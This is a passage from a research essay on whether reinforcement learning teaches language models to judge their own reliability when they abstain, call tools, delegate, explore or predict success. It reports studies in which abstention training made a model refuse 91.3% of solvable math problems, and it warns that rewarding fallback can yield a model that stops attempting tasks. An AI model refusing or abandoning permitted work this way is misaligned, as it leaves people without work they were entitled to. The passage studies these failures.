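Damani and colleagues found larger gains in ranking. Training with RLCR on HotpotQA raised AUROC on six other question sets from 0.54 to 0.68, and training on mathematics raised it on five others from 0.53 to 0.60. Calibration errors on these sets were 0.21 and 0.25, about half as large as after training that rewarded only correctness, but still large.

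The abstention results of Wei and colleagues favor reinforcement learning more strongly. They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on grade-school mathematics. The reinforcement-learning model solved 84.6% of the problems, up from 83.0% before training, and abstained on 2.7%. The supervised R-Tuning baseline had learned to say "I don't know" as a habit, refusing 91.3% of the problems and solving 2.4%. A better imitation baseline was possible, since R-Tuning's labels didn't match the scoring rule and it lacked the balancing that Wang and colleagues used. Small samples of text outside the training subject can also mislead. kalomaze shows one answer in which the model trained on questions about researchers correctly rejected a false claim on another topic but got an unrelated detail wrong.

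One comparison bears directly on whether the model must learn from its own current attempts. When Ma and colleagues trained the confidence part off-policy rather than on-policy, calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.22 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%. They conclude that off-policy training disturbs the reasoning the model has already learned, so the comparison doesn't isolate self-judgment. Damani and colleagues suggest another reason to expect an on-policy advantage. During reinforcement learning, a model's confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves, which may teach it something more general than fixed labels can. They did not test this. The supervised model's poor ranking on new subjects would fit their suggestion, but it would also fit ordinary overfitting to mathematics.

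## Tool use and delegation: decisions that depend on knowing one's own reliability

A model that can search the web, run code, ask a person or delegate to another agent gets more right answers if it takes outside help only when that help is more reliable than its own work. Pass-or-fail grading is therefore enough to reward good choices about when to use a tool. A model earns reward for abstaining or stating an accurate confidence only if developers write a rule for it into the score, so pressure toward self-knowledge should be easiest to find in tool use.

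### The tool-choice rule

Let p be the model's chance of succeeding by itself, s its chance of succeeding with the tool, and c the cost of a call, measured in right answers. The model should use the tool if

s − c > p

Suppose a problem needs a ten-step derivation, the model gets each step right with probability q, and one wrong step spoils the result. Working by hand then succeeds with probability q¹⁰, while a code tool succeeds 75% of the time. The two options are equally good at q = 0.75^(1/10), or about 0.972. A model that gets 98% of steps right succeeds 82% of the time by hand, so it should work by hand. A model that gets 95% right succeeds only 60% of the time that way, so it should write code.

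If q is 0.95 on half of the training prompts and 0.98 on the other half, a model that always works by hand earns 0.71 per problem, one that always uses the tool earns 0.75, and one that chooses by q earns about 0.78. The table shows how these rewards change with a penalty per tool call or a wider range of prompts. The last column gives the number of episodes a researcher would need from each of two models, one that chooses by q and one that always uses the better single method, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

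| Values of q | Cost per call | Always by hand | Always the tool | Choosing by q | Episodes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 2,500 |
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | no difference |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 430 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 140 |

A penalty per tool call strengthens the pressure for self-modeling only up to a point. Self-knowledge helps most when always calling the tool and always working by hand earn about the same reward. At a penalty of 0.16, working by hand is better on every prompt, so the model gains nothing from knowing its own reliability.

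In a run of a million attempts, 2,500 episodes is not many, so the pressure in the first row is weak but real. The harder part is for the network to start distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. While it treats them alike, it gets updates toward the tool on the 0.95 prompts, where the tool is better by 0.15, and away from it on the 0.98 prompts, where the tool is worse by 0.07. The updates toward the tool outweigh the others, so the network learns to use it everywhere.

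That habit then changes slowly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Harnessing Uncertainty* that the average squared size of the update to a choice, measured at the network's output, is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. This is 0.5 for a model that calls the tool half the time and 0.02 for one that calls it 99% of the time.

The example also assumes that the tool replaces the model's own work. If the model can do both and recognize the better answer, an unpenalized call never hurts, so the best policy is to call the tool every time. Developers who don't penalize tool calls may therefore remove the pressure for self-modeling altogether.

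### Telling self-knowledge from a cue

If all the 0.95 prompts are long and all the 0.98 prompts are short, the rule "write code for long problems" earns the same 0.78 as knowing q. A fixed habit like this also limited the argument about abstention, and it can't be detected from average scores.

Researchers could test the model by swapping in a better or worse tool. With a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, the break-even q rises to 0.990, and the model should use the tool on both kinds of prompt. With a 50% tool, it falls to 0.933, and the model should use the tool on neither. A model that still writes code only for long problems is following a habit. But a model that passes this test may just have learned how good the tool is and moved its length cutoff to match.

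Swapping the tool therefore tests whether the model's decisions depend on the tool's reliability. To test whether they depend on the model's own reliability, researchers have to change the model, for example by giving the same prompts to a second model that fails on different ones. If the decisions reflect self-knowledge, each model's decisions should fit its own failures better than the other model's.

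### Penalizing needless calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measured models' "tool overuse rate", the share of all questions that a model can answer without tools but uses a tool on anyway. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. Llama solves 82% of these problems unaided, so it called a tool on about four in five of the problems it could have solved by itself.

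They then trained five models on solutions that mix steps from memory with steps that use a tool. Overuse on GSM8K fell to 38% for Llama and 16% for Mistral. On harder contest problems, Llama's rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%.

In this supervised training, GPT-4o decided which steps needed a tool, using the source data as a guide. All five models learned from the same decisions, although their unaided accuracy on the contest problems ranged from 17% to 72%. After training, Mistral-7B, the weakest, made the fewest tool calls on those problems (0.60 per problem), and Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two strongest, made the most (0.94). If the models were using tools to make up for their own weaknesses, the weaker ones would have made more calls. The training seems to have taught them which kinds of step usually need a tool, which is useful but isn't knowledge of their own reliability.

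Reinforcement learning can fit the decision to use a tool to the particular model. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) assumes that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of tool calls that leads to a right answer. Its method, OTC, multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of calls. In the PPO version for search, a right answer earns 1 without searching, 0.87 after one search, 0.71 after two and 0.50 after four. A wrong answer earns nothing. If one search would lead to a right answer 45% of the time, answering from memory gives a higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is above 0.87 × 0.45, or 39%.

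The GRPO version compares the number of tool calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt at the same question so far. That target comes from the model's own earlier attempts, so two models can get different targets for the same question.

The comparison method, Search-R1, rewards only correct answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, and on TriviaQA, which was not.

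| Training | Searches, Natural Questions | Accuracy | Searches, TriviaQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with PPO | 3.28 | 44.9% | 3.35 | 59.6% |
| OTC with PPO | 1.04 | 44.6% | 1.07 | 62.3% |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 1.70 | 39.9% | 1.70 | 57.8% |
| OTC with GRPO | 0.99 | 44.4% | 0.43 | 59.7% |

Without a penalty, the model searched more than it needed to. With PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.28 searches on Natural Questions and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1.74, although the larger model knows more. Models of these sizes trained without search answered 27.0% and 22.6% of the questions correctly. This compares only two sizes, but it suggests that rewarding correctness alone doesn't make a model base its searches on what it doesn't know.

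It is less clear what the penalty teaches. On Natural Questions, both versions of OTC average almost exactly one search per question, which is what "always search once" would produce. On new question sets, the GRPO version searched 0.43 times per question on TriviaQA, 0.74 times on PopQA and 1.22 times on Musique, whose questions require several facts. It must have answered more than half of the TriviaQA questions from memory, and it didn't lose accuracy. The model may have some sense of which answers it knows, or it may just search less when a question looks like trivia. To separate the two, researchers would have to check whether the TriviaQA questions it didn't search for were the ones it gets right without searching.

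OTC did about as well with a code tool. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 2.1 calls per problem to 0.7 and kept its accuracy of 36.7%. A smaller model lost 3.3 percentage points, or one problem on this 30-problem contest.

*AdaTIR* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the reward to the difficulty of the problem. In its comparison, which allowed each model at most one tool call, OTC consistently lost accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. AdaTIR improved accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.6 points, or two problems, with 44.4% fewer calls. OTC's official code is not public and its original experiments allowed three calls, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

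Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that combining correctness and a tool penalty into a single score creates a dilemma that no weighting resolves. The table in the ten-step derivation shows a mild version of this dilemma: a penalty of 0.04 made self-knowledge more valuable, while a penalty of 0.16 made it worthless. A developer can't set the penalty well without knowing roughly how reliable the model is.

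A fall in tool use does not necessarily mean a model has become better at judging when it needs tools. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that could use image tools made about 0.63 calls per problem at the start of reinforcement learning and 0.10 to 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps. The paper interprets this as the model learning to be selective, but the same drop would occur if the model had become less likely to call tools whether or not they would help.

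Training with a tool also changes the reliability that the model is supposed to estimate. In a student report for a Stanford course, Maty trained a half-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with a calculator. Maty reports that rewarding only the final result leads such models to rely on the tool for arithmetic, and that their ability collapses when the tool is removed. Removing the tool is a useful control because it measures p directly. If p is close to zero on every problem, always calling the calculator is correct, and training creates no pressure to distinguish between problems.

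### Predicting success before taking on a task

A model that has to decide whether to use a tool or delegate before it starts a task can't use signs of trouble in its own work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved with capability.

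Barkan and colleagues' second experiment is a good test of how models decide whether to accept a task. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve one coding task. The model could decline, or accept and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve the next one. Always accepting or always declining would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew its abilities perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

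GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer as it saw its failures, and was accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so it must have declined mainly the tasks it was more likely to fail. The model had this information from the start, and experience only taught it to act on it. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their own success, and lost money because those estimates were too high.

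This learning happened within a single conversation and didn't change any weights, so it shows what a model can do with feedback, not what it would learn from reinforcement learning. It is consistent with Schulman's view that a usable signal exists and training only has to connect it to a decision.

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment bears more directly on training. Ten models worked on software problems from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The researchers expected the reasoning models to do better, because training to reason might encourage models to be well calibrated and to change course. The reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, because their confidence rose slowly even on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident.

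This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that long training on outcomes makes models good judges of their own chances as a side effect. The models differ in much more than reinforcement learning, and the newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. *RPRA* also points the other way. It asked models to predict, before answering, how another model would grade their answer. Larger models, especially reasoning models, did this well without being trained to, while smaller models needed fine-tuning or a report card on their past results in the prompt. But a model can predict a grade partly from how hard the question looks, without knowing anything about itself.

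### Handing the work to a stronger model

Some agents delegate by design. In *Agent-as-Tool* (2025), a planner trained with GRPO passes its search queries to a second agent, which runs the searches and returns a summary. The planner's reward therefore depends on both agents' reliability.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To label the correct choice, they had the model attempt each question five times before training. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if any attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were. In GRPO training, the model received +1 when its choice matched the label and −1 when it didn't. They also trained three supervised versions on the same labels.

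They measured the choices with macro F1, which averages a score for each of the two options, so a model that always picks the same one gets at most 0.5. They compared each model's choices with what it could solve after training, since training might have changed that. The results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics were:

| Training | Macro F1 | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
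| Supervised, label only | 0.41 | 13% |
| Supervised, with an explanation by the model itself | 0.65 | 95% |
| Supervised, with an explanation by a stronger model | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on mathematics for all six models Yang and colleagues trained. Its lead on science was smaller, and for Qwen3-14B two of the supervised versions did better, scoring 0.61 and 0.60 against 0.57. Supervised training also improved when they added safeguards against losing ability. Mixing in ordinary mathematics problems brought Qwen3-4B to 0.75, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same set of runs.

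Both methods used the same labels, so reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't come from better information about the model's successes. One difference is that the supervised models imitated explanations that the model, or a stronger one, had written after seeing the correct choice. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reason from the question to the choice, as it must in use.

Yang and colleagues also ran controls for surface cues. The mathematics questions came from three benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a model could do well by recognizing the benchmark alone. They shuffled the delegation choices within each benchmark, which kept the number of delegated questions the same but changed which questions were delegated. Macro F1 fell by 3 to 10 points, depending on the model, so the trained models distinguish between questions from the same benchmark. But for Qwen3-4B, training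 had raised macro F1 by 29 points, so at least two thirds of that gain would remain if the model knew only which benchmark a question came from and how often to delegate there.

On Omni-MATH, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest. But most models find the same problems hard, so even choices that vary from question to question might follow general difficulty rather than the model's own ability. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the Qwen models with OLMoE, a model from another family, on 722 programming problems, and estimated each model's success rate on every problem from 32 attempts. The correlation between a Qwen model's choices and its own success rate was 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success rate, while the correlation with OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the Qwen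 model's own.

This is the best evidence in this area that a trained choice reflects the abilities of the particular model making it. The policies had trained only on mathematics or science, so they weren't repeating answers they had learned about these problems. The correlations are modest, though, and OLMoE is fairly different from Qwen. A model from Qwen's own family, with similar training data, would be a harder test because it would share more of Qwen's weaknesses.

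Yang and colleagues swapped solvers within the Qwen family. The share of problems that the policy trained for Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve differed by 0.3 percentage points from the share that model could get right. When they paired the policy trained for Qwen3-8B with the smaller model, it chose to solve 11 points more than that model could get right. Over all pairings, the average gap was 4.9 points for matched policies and 7.2 for mismatched ones. These figures compare totals rather than individual problems, so a policy that ranked problems by general difficulty and only adjusted its cutoff to suit the solver could produce the same result.

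In deployment, the value of choosing when to delegate depends on the penalty for each call to the larger model. Qwen3-1.7B alone answered 60% of mathematics questions correctly, and a much larger Qwen model answered 86%. Letting the small model choose which questions to delegate gave 73%, compared with 65% for delegating the same number at random. Always delegating would still be more accurate. The random result implies that the small model delegated about a fifth of the questions, so selective delegation beats always delegating only if the penalty per call is more than roughly 0.16 of a right answer.

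### Learning when to ask from outcomes alone

Yang and colleagues' reward grades the model's choice against a label, which gives more guidance than an ordinary score. In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* (2025), training also grades the model's judgment itself. The model writes its own tasks, learns to match its difficulty estimates to its actual success rate, and sometimes asks for a correct solution to a task it considers beyond its ability.

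In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) treats asking for help as a decision a model can make partway through a task. The model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success and hands over the task when continuing has a worse expected outcome than deferring. The estimate comes from labeled past attempts because Shaikh considers raw entropy an inadequate guide. A simulation matched the theory's predictions, but Shaikh designed the process that generated its data, and a real model may not show such clear signs of trouble.

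*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses no labels for which problems are too hard. The model learns when to fall back by interacting with the environment, which is the kind of training the pressure argument describes. The paper warns that rewarding fallback can, in the worst case, produce a model that always falls back and stops solving tasks, as happened to some of the models trained to abstain. A model that rarely tries also gets little evidence about which tasks it could have solved.

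## Does exploration reward a model for knowing itself?

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model gets little evidence about tasks or methods it rarely tries, so its current habits limit what it can learn next. Pretraining, by contrast, shows a model many ways to do long multiplication, whichever one it prefers. If the model always solves 47 × 86 by rounding during reinforcement learning, its scores can't show that splitting the numbers into tens and ones works better. Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, to find out how good they are.

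### Trying what one is unsure of

Exploring lowers reward in the short run, so an efficient learner explores where it has the most to learn. That requires an estimate of its own uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, the learner keeps a range of plausible success rates for each method. At each step it draws one rate at random from each range and uses the method with the highest draw.

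Suppose a model has succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts with rounding and in 1 of 2 with splitting. If it started with every success rate equally likely, its estimates are now about 0.60 and 0.50, but the range of plausible rates is much wider for splitting. It might draw 0.58 for rounding and 0.71 for splitting, so it splits. If that attempt succeeds, its estimate for splitting rises to 0.60, about the same as for rounding.

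Before that attempt, the learner had about a 36% chance of choosing splitting. If it had instead succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts with splitting, its estimate would also have been 0.50, but its chance of choosing splitting would have been only about 8%. The two cases differ only in how much evidence the learner has, which is a fact about the learner and not about multiplication.

Other methods reward the learner for exploring. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) lists several, some of which reward an agent for being surprised by what happens. But pure noise stays surprising, so it keeps producing reward even though there is nothing to learn from it. Learning-progress rewards avoid this problem by rewarding improvement instead. If the model's success rate on a kind of problem has risen from 20% to 35%, the reward is 0.15. A success rate stuck at 0% or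 99% gives no reward. To seek out problems where it will be rewarded, the learner has to anticipate where its own abilities are about to improve.

The policy gradient doesn't direct exploration toward untested methods. A language model explores only because a program samples its tokens at random. If it has a 1% chance of using a method, it tries that method about once in a hundred attempts, whether it has never tested the method or has tested it a thousand times and found it worse.

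Training also doesn't reward the model for exploring more cleverly. The benefit of an informative attempt comes in later updates, but the policy gradient credits each token only with the score of its own attempt. If the model tries splitting as an experiment and fails, the update makes that experiment less likely, however informative it was.

### Practice problems near the limit of one's ability

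Developers can still speed up learning by choosing the practice problems well. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, asked which problems would change a model most. They compared the model with the best policy it could reach under a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. For a problem with pass rate p, they give a lower limit on the distance between the two:

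p(1 − p) / (2β²)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always passes or always fails. The approximation is good when β is large, but at β = 1 and p = 0.9, the paper's exact formula gives a distance of 0.035, which is below the supposed lower limit of 0.045. When the penalty is weak, the distance peaks at a lower pass rate, for example near 0.19 when β = 0.2. A simpler argument also gives a peak at p = 0.5. If the baseline is the model's own pass rate, the average squared weight on an attempt is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

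Bae and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times to measure the pass rate, then trained only on problems of intermediate difficulty. This raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points. The model never had to predict the pass rates. Accurate predictions would have saved the 16 attempts on each rejected problem, but that would have helped the developer without raising the model's score.

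*The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* adds a reward for how accurately a model predicts its own success. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B writes a short program and predicts how many of its eight attempts to work out the program's result will be right. Its reward is one minus the gap between the predicted and actual success rates, so predicting five successes and getting three earns 0.75. If all eight attempts fail, the training code may request a solution from a larger model, favoring tasks that the small model predicted would be hard and that look unfamiliar to it. The code did this for 157 of 12,800 training tasks (1.23%).

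The table compares this method with *Absolute Zero* (2025), an earlier method in which one model also writes and solves coding tasks.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 51.2% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 22.3% | 53.0% |
| Predicting difficulty, no outside help | 28.0% | 53.3% |
| With outside help, tasks ranked at random | 28.4% | 53.6% |
| With outside help, tasks ranked by difficulty and unfamiliarity | 32.3% | 53.9% |

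The gain in mathematics is large for a model that practiced only on code. More than half of the benefit of outside help came from one set of contest problems, on which accuracy rose from 27.5% to 40.0%. Asking for help twice as often removed the benefit.

The predictions' average score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.6 in about 50 steps, which still leaves an average error of almost 0.4, or about three attempts in eight. Always predicting eight successes out of eight would give an average score equal to the model's success rate, which settled at around 0.6. The score therefore doesn't show that the model can tell which tasks it will solve.

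Some of the improvement may also come from learning the scale. The prompt asks for a difficulty from 0 (easiest) to 8 (hardest), while the reward is based on the number of successes. If the code compares the two directly, a model that correctly rates an easy task as 1 gets a low score until it learns to reverse its ratings. The prompt also sets a target difficulty of 4 or 5, so the model could learn to write one familiar kind of task and always give the same number.

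The evidence that the model recognizes tasks beyond its ability is even weaker. The training code identifies those tasks after eight failures, and the model's prediction of difficulty only helps rank them. Ranking them at random removed most of the benefit, but the original ranking combines predicted difficulty with unfamiliarity, so this test doesn't show that the predictions mattered.

Other methods reward a model for writing problems of the right difficulty without asking it for a prediction. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) starts with two copies of a model, one to write questions and one to answer them. The writer's reward is highest when half of the answerer's ten sampled answers match the most common answer. Qwen3-4B gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2.4 points when the writer was not trained. After several rounds, performance declined in models of every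 size, earliest in the smallest.

In *SPICE* (2025) and in the method of Chen and colleagues, the same model writes and solves the problems. Chen and colleagues reward it for writing questions on which some but not all of its answers agree. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication. It first wrote problems such as 563 + 247 − 189, and 20 steps later it wrote ones such as 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. These problems suit the model's ability, but it could have learned to write them by following a rule such as "make the expression longer", without estimating its own chance of success.

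Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, show that even this much learning may be unnecessary. They use an untrained question writer to propose a revision of each question, and the training code samples answers from the solver to measure how challenging the revision is. The code always accepts a revision that scores higher and sometimes accepts one that scores lower. The method was competitive with *R-Zero* and took 52% to 61% less time. Measuring the solver's performance can therefore replace training the question writer, which removes one place where a model might have learned to predict itself.

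Aiming for a pass rate of one half has its own weakness. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which is about learning to use tools, argues that uncertainty measures how confused a model is, not whether solving the problem would improve it. A model guessing the result of a coin flip will always be right about half the time, and practice teaches it nothing. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree. This disagreement may be closer to the uncertainty that Thompson sampling uses, because different learners should come to agree as they get more evidence. But here too, the training code measures the disagreement, and no model has to predict it.

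### Narrower outputs

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model explore less over time. Researchers call this entropy collapse, because the model comes to put nearly all its probability on a few tokens. A Thompson sampler also narrows its choices, but only as evidence accumulates. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that language models narrow their choices even when the grades are random and so contain no evidence.

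They trace this to the clipping in PPO and GRPO, usually set at 20%. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.01. The likely token can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it. The rare token reaches its upper limit at 0.012, and further updates in its favor stop there. The lower limit has the opposite effect because it stops a rare token from being pushed down too far. With both limits at 20%, the upper one has the larger effect, so the model's outputs become less varied. *Spurious Rewards* instead says that the lower limit favors tokens that are already likely.

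The effect depends on pretraining making the model confident. In a small Qwen model, one token had a probability of at least 0.7 at 88% of positions before training and at 97% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from random weights, entropy stayed roughly constant.

Part of the narrowing is fixable. With correct grades, removing the upper limit raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while its average accuracy per attempt barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%). But correct grades lowered entropy even without the upper limit, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found some collapse with no clipping. Learning should produce some narrowing, since a model that has found a better method should use it more. The result with random grades shows that a model can also become more certain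 without learning anything, so its entropy is a poor measure of how much it has explored.

Language models may not have needed much exploration so far. An agent that learns a video game from scratch has to discover every useful move itself, and it can get stuck when bad play produces bad data. A language model starts with the approaches that people described in its pretraining text. If the model still doesn't find a behavior during reinforcement learning, developers usually add examples of it to the earlier training data. As long as that works, the model gains little from exploring better, or from the self-knowledge that better exploration would require.

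### Trying, failing and retrying within one episode

Exploration within a single long episode is different, because the final score depends on what the model finds out along the way. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a software bug among ten equally likely candidates and has time to test five. It finds the cause 41% of the time if it picks at random from all ten for each test, and 50% of the time if it never repeats a test. With ten tests, the figures are 65% and 100%. So even a pass-or-fail grade rewards the agent for keeping track of what it has already tested.

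Keeping track of what it has tried requires little self-knowledge, because the record is in the text the model has written, but deciding whether to retry a failed approach requires more. Suppose approach A has a 0.7 probability of being right and approach B has a 0.3 probability. If the model tries A and fails, either A was wrong, or A was right and the model made a mistake in carrying it out.

| Chance of carrying out the right approach correctly | Chance that A is right after one failure | Better next step |
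|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | Switch to B |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | Retry A |

The best next step after a failure can depend on how reliable the model is, so two models that see the same failure could do best by taking opposite steps. The reward for choosing well comes in the same episode, so the policy gradient credits the choice. This makes the pressure for self-modeling stronger within an episode than between episodes, where an informative failure only lowers the score. But as with abstention and tool use, a fixed habit such as "always switch after one failure" may earn just as much if the model is equally reliable on every task.

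Some training methods add to this pressure. In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Wang and colleagues compute the average entropy of each step an agent takes. They strengthen the updates for confident steps, weaken those for uncertain ones, and add a bonus for steps that lead to a more confident next step. A model that could anticipate its own later uncertainty would earn more of this bonus, but so would one that kept to familiar actions. The method beat GRPO on shopping, household and search tasks, but the training code calculates the entropy, so these results don't show whether the agents could predict it.

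There is little direct evidence that long episodes teach models to judge their own attempts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses another language model to look for backtracking and case-by-case work in written solutions, but a model can learn to write "this approach won't work" without having a good estimate of whether the approach or its own execution was at fault. The software experiment by Barkan and colleagues is more relevant, and in it the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

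## Predicting one's own success versus being able to report it

When Barkan and colleagues asked the Claude Sonnet models partway through a software task how likely they were to succeed, the models' stated estimates rose slowly even on tasks they went on to fail. But a model's network could also contain a better estimate that never appears in its answers. Reinforcement learning theory defines the quantity such an estimate would track, and even programs without language learn to estimate it.

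### The value of a state

The value of a state is the average reward an agent will get from that point if it goes on acting as it does now:

V(s) = E[ R | s, acting as this policy does ]

For a language model, s is the text so far and R is the score at the end. With pass-or-fail grading, V(s) is the model's chance of passing from that point.

The value depends on who is acting. If a grandmaster wins a certain chess endgame 90% of the time and a club player wins it 55% of the time against the same opponent, the same position has a value of 0.9 for the grandmaster and 0.55 for the club player. Similarly, the model that split half the time and rounded half the time on 47 × 86 had a value of 0.7 at the start, 0.9 once it had begun to split, and 0.5 once it had begun to round. After training has taught it to always split, the value at the start is 0.9, although the problem and the answer key are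 the same.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, estimates its own results in this sense. Its network outputs a probability for each legal move and a number that predicts how the game will end. Training moves that number toward the results of AlphaZero's own games. AlphaZero uses the number to choose moves, favoring lines of play that lead to positions with high predictions. If an early version wins a difficult endgame from the better side 60% of the time, and a later version wins it 95% of the time, the prediction for that position rises during training.

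AlphaZero can't report anything about itself, because it has no way to take in questions or produce words. Its prediction also combines its own skill with the strength of the position, as the cliff walker's table combined the agent's slips with the danger of the cliff.

### Where a language model could get such an estimate

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s). *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes that developers have to keep training the critic as the model changes, so that it predicts reward under the new policy. This estimate usually stays outside the model that writes the text. Some versions of PPO instead use one network both to choose tokens and to predict value, much as AlphaZero uses one network for moves and value. Training on value errors then also adjusts weights that help choose the tokens,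 which directly pushes the model to carry an estimate of its own success. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains no critic, so any such estimate inside the model is a by-product.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect this by-product. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety, the best policy satisfies

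log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing, and τ sets how much weight variety gets. V appears in the formula, so a capable policy may encode it. Xu and colleagues present this as motivation, not as a proof.

The formula supports this idea less than it seems to. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the model has to choose between two tokens. In one state, the tokens lead to success 90% and 80% of the time, and in another, 20% and 10% of the time. The best policy picks the better token with a probability of 0.73 in both states, because only the difference between the success rates matters. The network therefore has to represent which token is better and by how much, but not whether success is likely.

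A model benefits from estimating its own chance of success when one of its options, such as abstaining or calling a tool, earns the same reward however capable the model is. The policy gradient therefore creates pressure to learn such an estimate in tasks that allow abstention or outside help. The pressure is much weaker in a mathematics problem where the model can only keep writing.

### Reading predicted success from activations

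Researchers look for such an estimate by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether the model will answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right and, separately, for questions it got wrong. Their probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie along the direction from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average.

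For six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They also asked each model to state its confidence, and trained a classifier on a separate model's embedding of the question, without using the tested model's activations. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Stated confidence | Classifier on question text |
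|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe, but the probe carried over much better to new subjects. The probe failed on GSM8K, where no method did much better than chance. As few as 160 labeled questions were enough to train a usable probe. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions without being told they could, and the probe gave those questions its lowest scores. This fits Schulman's assumption that a model already has a signal of whether it knows the answer, and that training only has to connect that signal to what the model says.

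A probe can also predict success at programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.66 when predicting from the length of the prompt. When a model reasons at length, its success depends more on what happens along the way, which may make it harder to predict at the start. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B set to high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached only 0.64, while a more flexible probe reached 0.76.

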